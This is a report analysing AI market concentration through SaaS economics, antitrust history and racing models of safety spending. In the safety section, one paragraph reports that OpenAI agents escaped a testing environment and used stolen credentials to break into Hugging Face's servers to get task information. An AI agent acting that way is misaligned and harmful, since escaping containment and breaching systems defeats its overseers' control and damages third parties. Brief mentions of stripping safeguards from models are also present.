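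A software company could also lose revenue without losing a customer. Suppose a customer pays $50 a month for each of 100 sales staff, and agents then let 60 people do the same work. The monthly bill falls from $5,000 to $3,000 unless the software company can charge for the agents' work. *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆* ("Fire and ice for AI software shares as Wall Street fears the overthrow of SaaS"; 刘, 2026) reports an estimate from the research firm Gartner that agents could disrupt up to $234 billion of spending on business applications in 2030, about 20% of the total. Gartner's analyst still expects the industry to survive in a different form.

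The sales figures since February don't show a collapse. Salesforce, the largest seller of customer-management software, beat expectations in August (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce scoffs at SaaSpocalypse fears with a crushing earnings beat*). ServiceNow also had a strong quarter, and *AI Isn't Eating SaaS* (Sirois, 2026) describes both companies' shares as rising sharply. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) calls the sell-off a "misguided panic".

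The results of 2 December were more mixed. According to 刘, Salesforce's quarterly revenue rose by 13% to $11.63 billion, or by about 9% excluding a company it had bought. Snowflake's revenue rose by 43% to $1.74 billion. Only C3.ai's revenue fell, by about 29% to $53.2 million, which is less than half a percent of Salesforce's. C3.ai had specialised in AI for businesses well before the recent boom.

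Salesforce's shares had nevertheless fallen by about 27% during the year. A share price depends on profits many years ahead, so it can drop while sales are still rising. A standard formula for the value of a company whose payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate is:

value = next year's payment / (*r* − *g*)

Here *r* is the return that investors require and *g* is the growth rate. With a payment of $1, a required return of 10% and growth of 6%, the share is worth $25. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4.5%, its value falls 27% to $18.18, even if no customer cancels a subscription. The general fall in technology shares that autumn may also have contributed.

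Investors had some reasons to expect slower growth at Salesforce. Its operating cash flow fell 29% from a year earlier, and it forecast revenue for the next quarter slightly below what analysts expected. It also expected growth in contracted revenue due over the following 12 months to slow from 14% to about 9%, partly because of the timing of its acquisition.

Software companies can also keep their customers but earn less from each, because agents cost more to run than ordinary software. Snowflake's adjusted product margin fell from 76% to 72.6% in a year, and the company blamed part of the decline on AI work. On quarterly product revenue of $1.68 billion, that drop is about $57 million. Some of that money goes to cloud companies and model developers, which benefit from Snowflake's growth without having to replace Snowflake.

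Menlo argues that AI is expanding the software market, because new budgets paid for 55% of the past year's increase in AI spending. The increase was about $144 billion, so the other 45% comes to $65 billion taken from existing software and labour budgets. That is large enough to hold back growth at some software companies, though the figure doesn't separate the two budgets.

### How much of a service can a model supply?

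The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that people have already completed for pay, and measures how often reviewers consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

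A success rate below half can already be profitable. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project. An agent can attempt it for $20, and an expert charges $75 to check the result. If the agent fails, the freelancer does the job as before. Trying the agent first then costs, on average:

$95 + (1 − success rate) × $500

At a success rate of 2.5% this comes to $582, so the agent makes the project more expensive. The figure falls to $490 at 21% and $388 at 41.3%, a saving of 22%. The break-even rate is 19%. In little more than a year agents went from useless for this purpose to worth trying on every project, but a firm using them this way would still need freelancers for nearly three-fifths of its work. Checking costs matter just as much, since even Fable 5.2 would save nothing if the expert charged $250.

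A strong model without general intelligence could perform some services in full. The best candidates are jobs that a customer can describe fully in writing and whose errors are easy to find or fix, such as routine translation, transcription, product images, data cleaning and simple websites. People would still be needed where the job changes as they talk to the client, where the law requires a licensed professional, or where someone has to visit a building or persuade a reluctant manager. Many services involve both kinds of work. For example, an agent can draft a consultant's market analysis, but the client may be paying mainly for someone to interview its staff and defend an unpopular recommendation.

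Call centres also combine the two. An agent can tell a caller when a parcel will arrive, but a disputed insurance claim may need a person with authority to make an exception. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) found that call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left for other jobs stayed in customer service, sales or office work, usually on lower pay.

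The timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused the decline. Companies in rich countries may also have moved jobs abroad. In the Philippines, contact centres and similar businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). A fall of about 5% in nearly three years is also small for work that looks easy to automate. Even where AI replaces call-centre staff, the money may go to a company such as Salesforce, which sells its own AI customer-service agents.

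Developers have mostly entered services by helping customers use their models. OpenAI employs engineers who build systems inside customers' organisations. In December 2025 Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. For now, consulting firms are both partners and possible competitors to developers. Helping customers use models requires many skilled people, so it costs more to expand than sales of model access. It also teaches developers how a bank or an insurer operates, which could help them design products for those industries later.

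### Could cheap code create more competition?

AI also makes software much cheaper to write, which could lead to many more small suppliers. A textbook model of competition shows how. Suppose identical companies each pay a fixed cost *F* to enter a market and then choose how much to sell. With simple demand, the number of companies that can cover their costs, *n*, follows:

*n* + 1 = √(*M* / *F*)

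*M* measures the size of the market. If the market supports four companies and the fixed cost falls by 90%, *n* + 1 rises from 5 to 15.8, so the market can then support 14.

The result changes if writing code is only part of the fixed cost. Suppose it is 30%, and sales staff, security checks and customer support make up the rest. Making the code 90% cheaper then lowers the total by only 27%, *n* + 1 rises to 5.9, and the market still supports only four companies. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton also argued that where companies can attract customers by spending more on advertising or quality, they spend more as the market grows, and the higher cost keeps newcomers out. Cheap code should therefore create the most competition in simple tools that customers can try without much risk.

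Some of this competition has reached coding tools. Constantin reports that companies are replacing Cursor and Claude Code with open-source harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and that this has cut some coding bills by up to 97%. Ramp found that services offering cheap open models were among the fastest-growing suppliers to its customers. Anthropic still kept its lead. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that 43.8% of American businesses in its data paid Anthropic in August 2026, slightly more than in July.

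More small suppliers wouldn't necessarily mean less money for model developers, because a thousand new software companies could all buy their models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Menlo, developers' share of enterprise spending on AI rose from 50% to 69% in a year, while spending on everyone else rose from about $16 billion to $55 billion.

Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* predicts that the balance between model developers and independent software companies will depend on progress in models. If the best models keep improving quickly, companies that own both the model and the application may gain an advantage. If cheaper models become good enough, competition may shift to how well a product organises the work and how pleasant it is to use. The second outcome would be more likely if progress levelled off. More independent companies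 could then adapt an open-weight model, as Cursor did with Kimi, instead of paying a competitor for access, without fearing that a much better model would soon make the effort worthless. Salesforce and ServiceNow, which already have customers and records, could do the same.

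## What do earlier platform monopolies and antitrust cases show?

Like AI developers, IBM, AT&T, Microsoft and Google each controlled something that their competitors needed. American or European authorities accused each of them of using that control to shut competitors out. Some of these cases opened markets to new companies, but the cases took many years, and a new technology often weakened the dominant company before the law did.

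### IBM's software and AT&T's patents

In the 1960s IBM had roughly 70% of the market for mainframe computers. It included software, engineering help and training in the price of each machine, so independent software companies had to compete with products that seemed free. In January 1969 the US government sued IBM for monopolising the computer market. In June IBM announced that it would "unbundle", charging separately for most software and services. It had been planning the change since late 1968, partly because it expected a lawsuit. It cut hardware prices by only 3%, and customers then had to buy their software and support from IBM or someone else.

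The US government sued IBM under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which allows a company to have a monopoly but not to gain or keep one by excluding competitors. The trial began in 1975, but the government dropped the case in 1982 before any court decided whether IBM had broken that rule. Meanwhile, independent software companies had grown quickly. IBM's 1969 decision to price software separately from hardware helped them, but it did not create the industry, because firms such as Informatics were already selling programs before then.

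IBM lost much more control when personal computers arrived. It built its own PC in 1981 with Microsoft's operating system and Intel's processor, and competitors could soon buy the same parts.

A developer that includes a coding application in a cheap subscription puts independent companies that sell such applications in a position similar to that of IBM's software competitors in 1969. The independent companies have an advantage, though, because their applications can use several developers' models, whereas most customers in 1969 had an IBM machine and needed programs that ran on it.

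Antitrust enforcement can force a dominant company to share its technology, as it did with AT&T. The company's Bell System served more than four-fifths of American telephones and bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. The government sued in 1949, arguing that this shut other equipment makers out of the market. Under a 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications.

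*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared the 7,820 patents covered by the Bell settlement with other companies' patents of the same age and technology that inventors had cited about as often before the case. Over the five years after the settlement, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose by about 17% relative to the matched group. Small and young companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Citations did not increase in telecommunications, because Bell still bought its equipment from itself and a better telephone switch had few other buyers.

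Companies outside telecommunications also knew that AT&T could not enter their markets, so free patents may not explain the whole increase. Still, the result suggests that technology does little to help a company that can't reach customers. Open-weight models already give application makers free technology, but an independent assistant might still fail if the makers of phones and office software favoured a different one. If progress levelled off, a free model would at least stay useful for longer, as Bell's patents did.

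### Network effects

In the simplest network effect, a direct one, each new user gives the others one more person to reach. A telephone network with *n* subscribers can connect *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of people, or 45 pairs for 10 subscribers and 190 for 20.

Network effects can also be indirect. In the 1990s, people bought Windows because it ran the most programs, and programmers wrote for Windows because it had the most users. A competitor needed thousands of programs to attract users, but programmers had little reason to write them until it had many users. According to the trial court in the Microsoft case, Windows had more than 70,000 applications, while IBM's competing OS/2 had about 2,500 at its peak.

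Search engines also gain an advantage from data. People's clicks show a search engine which results are useful, better results attract more people, and more people bring in more advertising money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) cites the court's findings that Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and that Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. This is roughly consistent with their market shares. Google had nearly 90% of American searches and Microsoft's Bing had 6%, so Google collected data about 15 times as fast.

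All three effects are weaker for AI models, which gain little from each extra user and depend less on user data than search engines do. A company can usually move a program to another model by changing the program's requests and retesting it, while moving a Windows program to OS/2 could mean rewriting it.

Assistants could have stronger indirect network effects than the models behind them. If travel companies and shops connected their services only to the two most popular assistants, a third assistant would have the same problem as OS/2. Open standards reduce this risk. Several developers' assistants support the Model Context Protocol, which lets a company build one connection and use it with all of them.

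Even strong network effects don't guarantee lasting dominance, because a network can shrink as quickly as it grew. Goldstein and Salib give the example of MySpace, a social network that collapsed after Facebook entered its market.

### Microsoft and the browser

Microsoft had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers. In the mid-1990s it saw Netscape's web browser and Sun Microsystems' Java programming language as threats, because both could run programs on any operating system and would have made Windows less necessary. Microsoft stopped computer makers from removing its own browser, Internet Explorer, and made deals with internet providers that kept Netscape away from their customers.

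The US government sued Microsoft in 1998. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the government's monopolisation case in 2001, using a test that American courts still apply. The government first has to show that the company has monopoly power and that its conduct harms competition. The company can then offer a justification, such as a better product. The government still wins if it disproves the justification or shows that the harm outweighs it. In this case, it was enough that Microsoft's conduct reasonably appeared capable of helping to preserve the Windows monopoly, and the government didn't have to prove that Netscape would have ended it.

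The appeals court threw out the trial judge's order to break up Microsoft. In the settlement that followed, the company had to let computer makers promote other browsers and disclose technical information that competitors' software needed to work with Windows.

The settlement came too late for Netscape. Internet Explorer had more than 90% of browser use by 2002, and it lost its lead only after Firefox arrived in 2004 and Google's Chrome in 2008. Windows remained dominant on personal computers, but smartphones made personal computers less important. Some commentators believe that the case made Microsoft too cautious to block Google in its browser. Nobody can test this without knowing what Microsoft would have done if it had not been prosecuted.

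AI developers resemble both Netscape and Microsoft in the Microsoft antitrust case. An agent that works with any company's software could weaken Windows or Google's search engine, as Netscape's browser might have weakened Windows. If one agent became dominant, its owner could make exclusive deals with phone makers and shut out the next competitor.

### Google's search monopoly and generative AI

Google paid companies such as Apple, Samsung and Verizon to make it the default search engine on their browsers and phones. These payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times Google's other search costs combined, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. About half of American searches went through these defaults. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta applied the Microsoft test and ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopolies in general search and search text advertising.

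Generative AI, which produces text and other content, was hardly part of the case at first. The two sides finished gathering evidence in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no witness at the 2023 trial called such products a near-term threat to search engines. At the 2025 hearing on remedies, the first witness talked almost entirely about generative AI. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), published that September, cites an Apple executive's testimony that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of AI chatbots.

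Mehta's remedies stop Google from using its old methods to promote its generative AI products. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for its Gemini app or make access to its Android app store depend on installing Gemini. It can still pay phone makers to include Gemini, but it can't make the payments depend on their keeping the app for more than a year or excluding competing AI products.

The remedies also let AI companies get data and services from Google. A company that plans to compete with Google in search and meets security standards can get some of Google's data about web pages and users' behaviour. It can also buy search results and text advertisements from Google for five years, but it can use the search results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year and a smaller share later. Google had once refused OpenAI's request for search results to keep ChatGPT's answers current,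 although it supplied them to Meta.

Google objected that chatbots were outside the market it had monopolised. Mehta responded by citing the Microsoft case, where the remedy covered server software even though the trial was mainly about browsers and Java. Courts can therefore extend a remedy to a new technology that might weaken the old monopoly. This is one way to deal with slow cases, but the government must first prove the original monopoly.

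Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, to ban it from favouring its own services, or to stop it from paying for defaults altogether. He worried that a ban on payments would hurt companies such as Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. But payments can preserve a monopoly even without exclusive contracts. If Google earns $100 a year in advertising from a phone user and gives the phone maker $36, a competitor that earns only $30 from the same user can't match that, even if it hands over everything. Mehta acknowledged that Google could outbid its competitors. He was more willing to allow the payments because AI companies were financially stronger than older search engines, and he said he might reconsider if competition did not recover.

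The judge also found that "the GenAI space is highly competitive", despite very unequal market shares. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of the American market in December 2024, with Gemini at 7% and Claude at 3%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 7,280, compared with nearly 8,000 for search in 2020. But search had been "frozen" for more than ten years, while new chatbots were reaching tens of millions of users within months and no model stayed far ahead for long. If progress levelled off, a court would have less evidence of such change, and the same market shares might look much more like a monopoly.

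Google and the government have both appealed. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), a Google vice-president, argues that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to". The government wants the appeals court to reconsider the ban on payments. PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy over 21 AI model share* reports that two technology-policy specialists support tougher remedies, arguing that generative AI can't restrain Google's search monopoly because the monopoly paid for Google's AI.

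In May 2026, Mehta declined to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet judge the harm, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that in the autumn both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

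### Meta and the definition of a market

Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had allowed both purchases, but in December 2020 it sued to undo them. It said Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family. Snapchat was the only other significant company in this market.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, regardless of its position in 2012 or 2020. By 2025, people spent much of their time on Facebook and Instagram watching short videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offered. When one of these services stopped working, many of its users moved to the others. Boasberg concluded that all four competed in one market and that Meta did not have a monopoly in that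 market.

The outcome of the FTC's case against Meta depended on which services the court counted as part of Meta's market. Suppose people spend 80 minutes a day on Meta's services, 20 on Snapchat, and 100 on TikTok and YouTube. Meta has 80% of a market that includes only its own services and Snapchat, but 40% if TikTok and YouTube are added. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC has asked an appeals court to reinstate the case. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports Meta's reply that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's.

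Google had tried a similar defence, arguing that it competed with specialised sites such as Expedia. The defence failed because each of those sites answers questions on only one subject, and their users also use general search engines more. Products with some of the same uses can therefore belong to different markets.

In a case against a model developer, the parties would probably argue about open-weight models. Authorities often ask whether a single company that owned every product in a proposed market could profitably raise prices by about 5%. Suppose one company owned all closed models, charged $10 for a certain amount of use and paid $4 to run them. Raising the price to $10.50 would earn another 50 cents on each sale it kept and cost $6 on each sale it lost. It would pay if the company lost less than:

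0.50 / (6 + 0.50) = 7.7% of its sales

If more customers than that switched to open-weight models, the market would have to include those models. Start-ups that can switch easily might well do so, but banks that have approved only one or two suppliers might not, so a court could define a separate market for large enterprises.

Even then, the government might struggle to prove a monopoly. In a 1945 case against the aluminium company Alcoa, a court said that 90% of a market was enough, 60 or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly too little. Anthropic had 55% of enterprise API spending in 2026, by Menlo Ventures' estimate, and the largest supplier on OpenRouter had 19% of tokens. Section 2 is also aimed mainly at single companies. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared 95% of the market and charged high prices without agreeing to do so, the government would have little basis for a monopolisation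 case.

Blocking an acquisition is easier than undoing it ten years later, but authorities must recognise the danger while the company being bought is still small. Nvidia agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is looking into the deal, but that Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million would normally be too small for a European review.

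### Favouring your own product and refusing to supply others

Starting in 2008, Google put its own shopping-comparison service in a prominent box at the top of its search results in Europe and pushed competing services far down the page. The European Commission began investigating in 2010 and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. It found that even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. Traffic to Google's service had grown 45-fold in Britain and 35-fold in Germany, while traffic to some competitors had suddenly fallen by 85% or more.

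The EU's highest court upheld the fine against Google in 2024. European law sometimes allows a dominant company to favour its own products, so the court looked at the circumstances. Shopping sites depended on Google for visitors, most people clicked only on the first few results, and the sites could not replace the visitors they lost. American authorities had investigated similar complaints and closed the case in 2013 without suing.

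Google responded to the European decision by letting competitors bid for places in the shopping box. Many of them complained that they had to pay for visitors they used to get free, and much of the traffic never returned. In November 2025, 15 years after the European investigation began, a Berlin court ordered Google to pay one of the competitors, Idealo, about €465 million in damages.

An application maker that can choose among several model suppliers is in a better position than a shopping site like Idealo, which depends on Google. But a shop that finds most of its customers through one popular AI agent would be in much the same position as Idealo.

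American law also gives companies wide freedom to refuse to supply competitors. The main case is the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*. Telecommunications law required Verizon, New York's main local telephone company, to let competitors use its network. A law firm whose telephone company relied on that network claimed that Verizon was deliberately slow to fill competitors' orders. The Court ruled that this didn't violate antitrust law. It reasoned that a duty to share could discourage companies from building valuable networks, and that judges are badly placed to set the price and terms of access.

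The Court left a narrow exception based on a 1985 case about ski resorts in Aspen, Colorado. The owner of three of Aspen's four mountains had sold a joint ticket with its only competitor for years, then stopped and refused to sell its own tickets to the competitor even at full price. This suggested that it was giving up profitable sales to damage the competitor. Verizon, by contrast, had never shared its network voluntarily.

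Later courts have interpreted the exception strictly, as in *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013). While developing Windows 95, Microsoft told software companies about some features their programs could use, then withdrew the information. That delayed the word processor WordPerfect, which competed with Microsoft's own Word. Novell, WordPerfect's former owner, lost because it could not show that Microsoft had given up short-term profits to harm competition.

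This rule protects a developer when a cut-off is immediately profitable. In the earlier example of an application with 100 customers, a developer that cut it off lost money if 20 of them switched to the developer and made money if 34 did. Taking 34 customers does more damage to the competitor, but the developer would have a stronger defence because it loses no money by the cut-off. A developer that has never sold access to its best model is even safer, since it has no earlier dealings to end.

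Facebook once had a policy similar to Anthropic's ban on using its models to build competing products. It refused some technical access to apps that copied its main functions, and in 2013 it used the policy against Vine, a short-video app. When the FTC challenged the policy, Judge Boasberg ruled in 2021 that a general policy of refusing to deal with competitors was lawful. He thought cutting off particular apps might have been illegal, but the cutoffs had happened too long ago for the remedy the FTC wanted.

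American courts are stricter about contracts that stop customers from using a competitor, and Google lost the search case over such contracts. Courts can also order a company to deal with competitors after it has broken the law. In 2025, an appeals court upheld an order giving other Android app stores access to the catalogue of apps in Google's store.

### What happens when a platform owner enters its sellers' markets

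Three studies measured what happens when a platform's owner starts selling products similar to those of the companies that use it. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, collected data on about 164,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon in 2013. Ten months later, Amazon was selling 3% of them itself. It mostly chose products with high sales and good reviews, and avoided those that took sellers a lot of work to offer. Sellers who faced competition from Amazon were less likely than similar sellers to expand on the site. Shipping became cheaper for customers, and demand for the products rose.

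The second study, *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019), examined app makers on Google's Android system. When Google seemed likely to enter a market, developers updated their apps in that market about 5% less and raised prices about 2%, compared with unaffected apps. After Google entered, they cut updates and raised prices further. They also moved some of their effort to new apps and to ones that Google didn't threaten. This shift may have benefited users in markets where many apps already did nearly the same thing.

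When a platform owner starts competing with apps on its own platform, the developers of those apps sometimes innovate more. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018) found that makers of Android photography apps released more major updates after Google launched Google Photos in 2015. The launch seems to have drawn attention to photography apps in general.

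Anthropic's move into coding fits the Amazon study well, since Cursor had already shown that programmers would pay for such a product. But Amazon and Google were adding products to large stores, and most sellers never had to compete with them. A model developer could expand one general agent into coding, legal work and customer service for much less than it would cost to build a separate product for each. The threat might therefore affect a larger share of application makers than the 3% of products that Amazon entered. It could also encourage application makers to specialise in work that depends on local knowledge or close relationships with customers.

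### How long cases take and what ends dominance

The table shows how long each case lasted and what happened to the company's position. The length runs from the lawsuit, or from the start of the European investigation, to the final settlement, dismissal or appeal.

| Case | Dates | What weakened the company's position |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1969–1982 | Personal computers |
| AT&T, patents | 1949–1956 | Little until later cases and new rules |
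| Microsoft | 1998–2004 | New browsers and smartphones |
| Google Shopping | 2010–2024 | Little change in Google's share of search |
| Google search | 2020, on appeal | Possibly AI chatbots |
| Meta | 2020, on appeal | TikTok and YouTube |

AI markets have moved much faster than antitrust cases. A typical frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its revenue share in 12 weeks, and a developer's technical lead lasts a year or two. By the time a court ruled on a monopoly that existed in 2026, another company might well lead the market. The monopolist might also have used those years to buy competitors or sign long contracts, as Google did in search.

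The breakup of AT&T is the clearest example of an antitrust remedy that changed a market. The government sued again in 1974, and AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, which it did in 1984. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% that year to about 55% a decade later. Microwave links also contributed to the decline, because they had made it cheaper for competitors to build long-distance networks.

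American courts have been reluctant to order break-ups in recent years. The government's attempts to break up Google's search business, its advertising-technology business and Meta have all failed, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

If AI models stopped improving, courts would have more time, since their evidence about the models would stay accurate for longer. But a developer's dominance would also be less likely to end by itself. IBM lost control of computing to a new kind of machine, and Facebook's competitors won users with a new kind of video service. A dominant AI developer would have less to fear from a better model, and competition would depend more on cheap copies, new applications and the courts.

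## Would dominant developers spend more or less on safety?

A dominant developer could afford more safety work than a struggling one and would have less reason to hurry, but it would also have less to fear from customers it had let down. Its safety spending would depend largely on who suffers when something goes wrong, because a larger market share gives a company more reason to protect its own business but little extra reason to protect outsiders.

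### What can go wrong without AGI

AI can cause serious harm without matching people at everything. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They were looking for information they needed for a task. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training.

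People can also misuse a model that works as intended, for example to find flaws in a hospital's software. Thieves who stole a model's trained parameters could run it without the developer's safeguards. If thousands of companies rely on the same model, one bad update could disrupt all of them at once.

These problems would remain after AI progress levelled off, and some would grow as companies gave more work to AI agents. Safety researchers would at least have more time to study each model before the next one replaced it.

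### Fewer rivals, less pressure to race

Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may lead developers to cut corners on safety, so they expect competition policy to conflict with safety policy if models become dangerous enough. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier developers likewise state that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a formal model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

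Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers losing to a successful rival as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know how capable either of them is, and both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team cuts its precautions, and the other team does the same. They stop at a level of 0.5, where the two effects cancel out, and the race ends in disaster half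 the time.

For *n* teams, the safety level at which nobody wants to change is:

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and *e* is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by dropping its own level just below 0.2, which would give the second team nearly a 20% chance of success instead of none. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, where the second team could win only by giving up all precautions. The leader's safety level rises with its lead, so in this version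 a market with one developer far ahead is safer.

The argument for concentration is weaker if AGI never arrives. Losing a race to AGI might mean losing everything, but a developer that comes second in an ordinary market still has a business. OpenAI, for example, kept a large business after Anthropic overtook it. The loss from coming second, *e*, is therefore low, and when *e* is 0.2 even five teams take full precautions. But a levelling-off could also strengthen the argument. If developers' capabilities became nearly equal (a low μ), a small saving on safety could decide who won a contract. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 0.5, the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

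The result that a team with no rivals takes every precaution also depends on assuming that a disaster would wipe out everything the winner hoped to gain. A real monopolist that bore only part of the damage would take fewer precautions.

Companies may also be able to agree to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that customers, liability law and regulation normally give companies incentives to make safe products, but that these incentives may be too weak for a new technology whose risks are hard to judge. If they are, developers face a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if everyone took care but each is tempted not to.

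Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion if both test their models thoroughly and $7 billion if neither does. If only one tests, it earns $6 billion and its faster rival earns $12 billion. Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Now suppose customers avoid untested models, so that a developer earns only $9 billion if it skips the tests and its rival doesn't. Testing is now the better choice for a developer that expects its rival to test, but skipping is still better ($7 billion against $6 billion) if it expects its rival to skip. Whether both test therefore depends on whether each trusts the other to do so.

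Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust, a large shared benefit from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates when others don't, a small advantage for a company that breaks the agreement, and a bad outcome for everyone if all of them cut corners. Having fewer companies would make it easier to build trust and check compliance. But an agreement between competitors to slow down can look like a cartel, which is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for an antitrust waiver for safety talks.

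### Shared reputation and the weakest developer

An accident at one company can damage a whole industry, because customers lose confidence in every supplier and governments impose rules on all of them. Suppose an accident would cost the AI industry $10 billion in lost business, split by market share. A developer with half the market would lose $5 billion, and one with a tenth would lose $1 billion. If preventing the accident cost $2 billion, only the larger developer would pay for it.

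This incentive exists only if the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident. If customers move to a competitor instead, the company that had the accident bears most of the loss. A small developer might lose its entire business, so it would also have a strong reason to be careful.

Companies can also work together to protect a shared reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the dozens of American utilities that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They didn't need a dominant company to lead them. But most had local monopolies and didn't compete for customers, which made it easier to share information about mistakes. This would be harder for AI developers that compete with each other.

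For misuse, the least careful developer may matter more than the average one, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of putting adequate safeguards on a dangerous ability. The chance that all of them succeed is 81% (0.9²) with two developers and 35% with ten.

Consistent with this concern, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are much smaller in the enterprise market. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades partly reflect how much a company publishes about its practices. The ranking also doesn't show that market share makes companies careful, because Anthropic already came first in the institute's 2024 index, when OpenAI was still the larger company.

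Concentration would do little to prevent misuse once open-weight models caught up with the leaders, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A dominant developer that refused dangerous requests would give software companies some time to fix flaws, but it couldn't stop people from using a free open-weight model instead.

### Customers who cannot leave, and harm to outsiders

Competition can make companies more careful when customers notice poor quality and can switch. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's top competition official thinks competition between AI companies helps protect against the risks they pose.

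The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist may choose the wrong quality, even when its customers would pay for something better, because it cares most about the customers who might leave. Suppose making an agent more reliable costs $2 a month per customer. Most customers would pay $6 more for the improvement, but they have no good alternative and will stay anyway. The few who are close to leaving value it at only $1. If the monopolist raises its price by $2, it loses some of those few, and if it raises its price by $1, it loses money on the improvement. It may therefore leave the agent as it is, whereas a competitor could offer the more reliable agent and win the customers who value it at $6.

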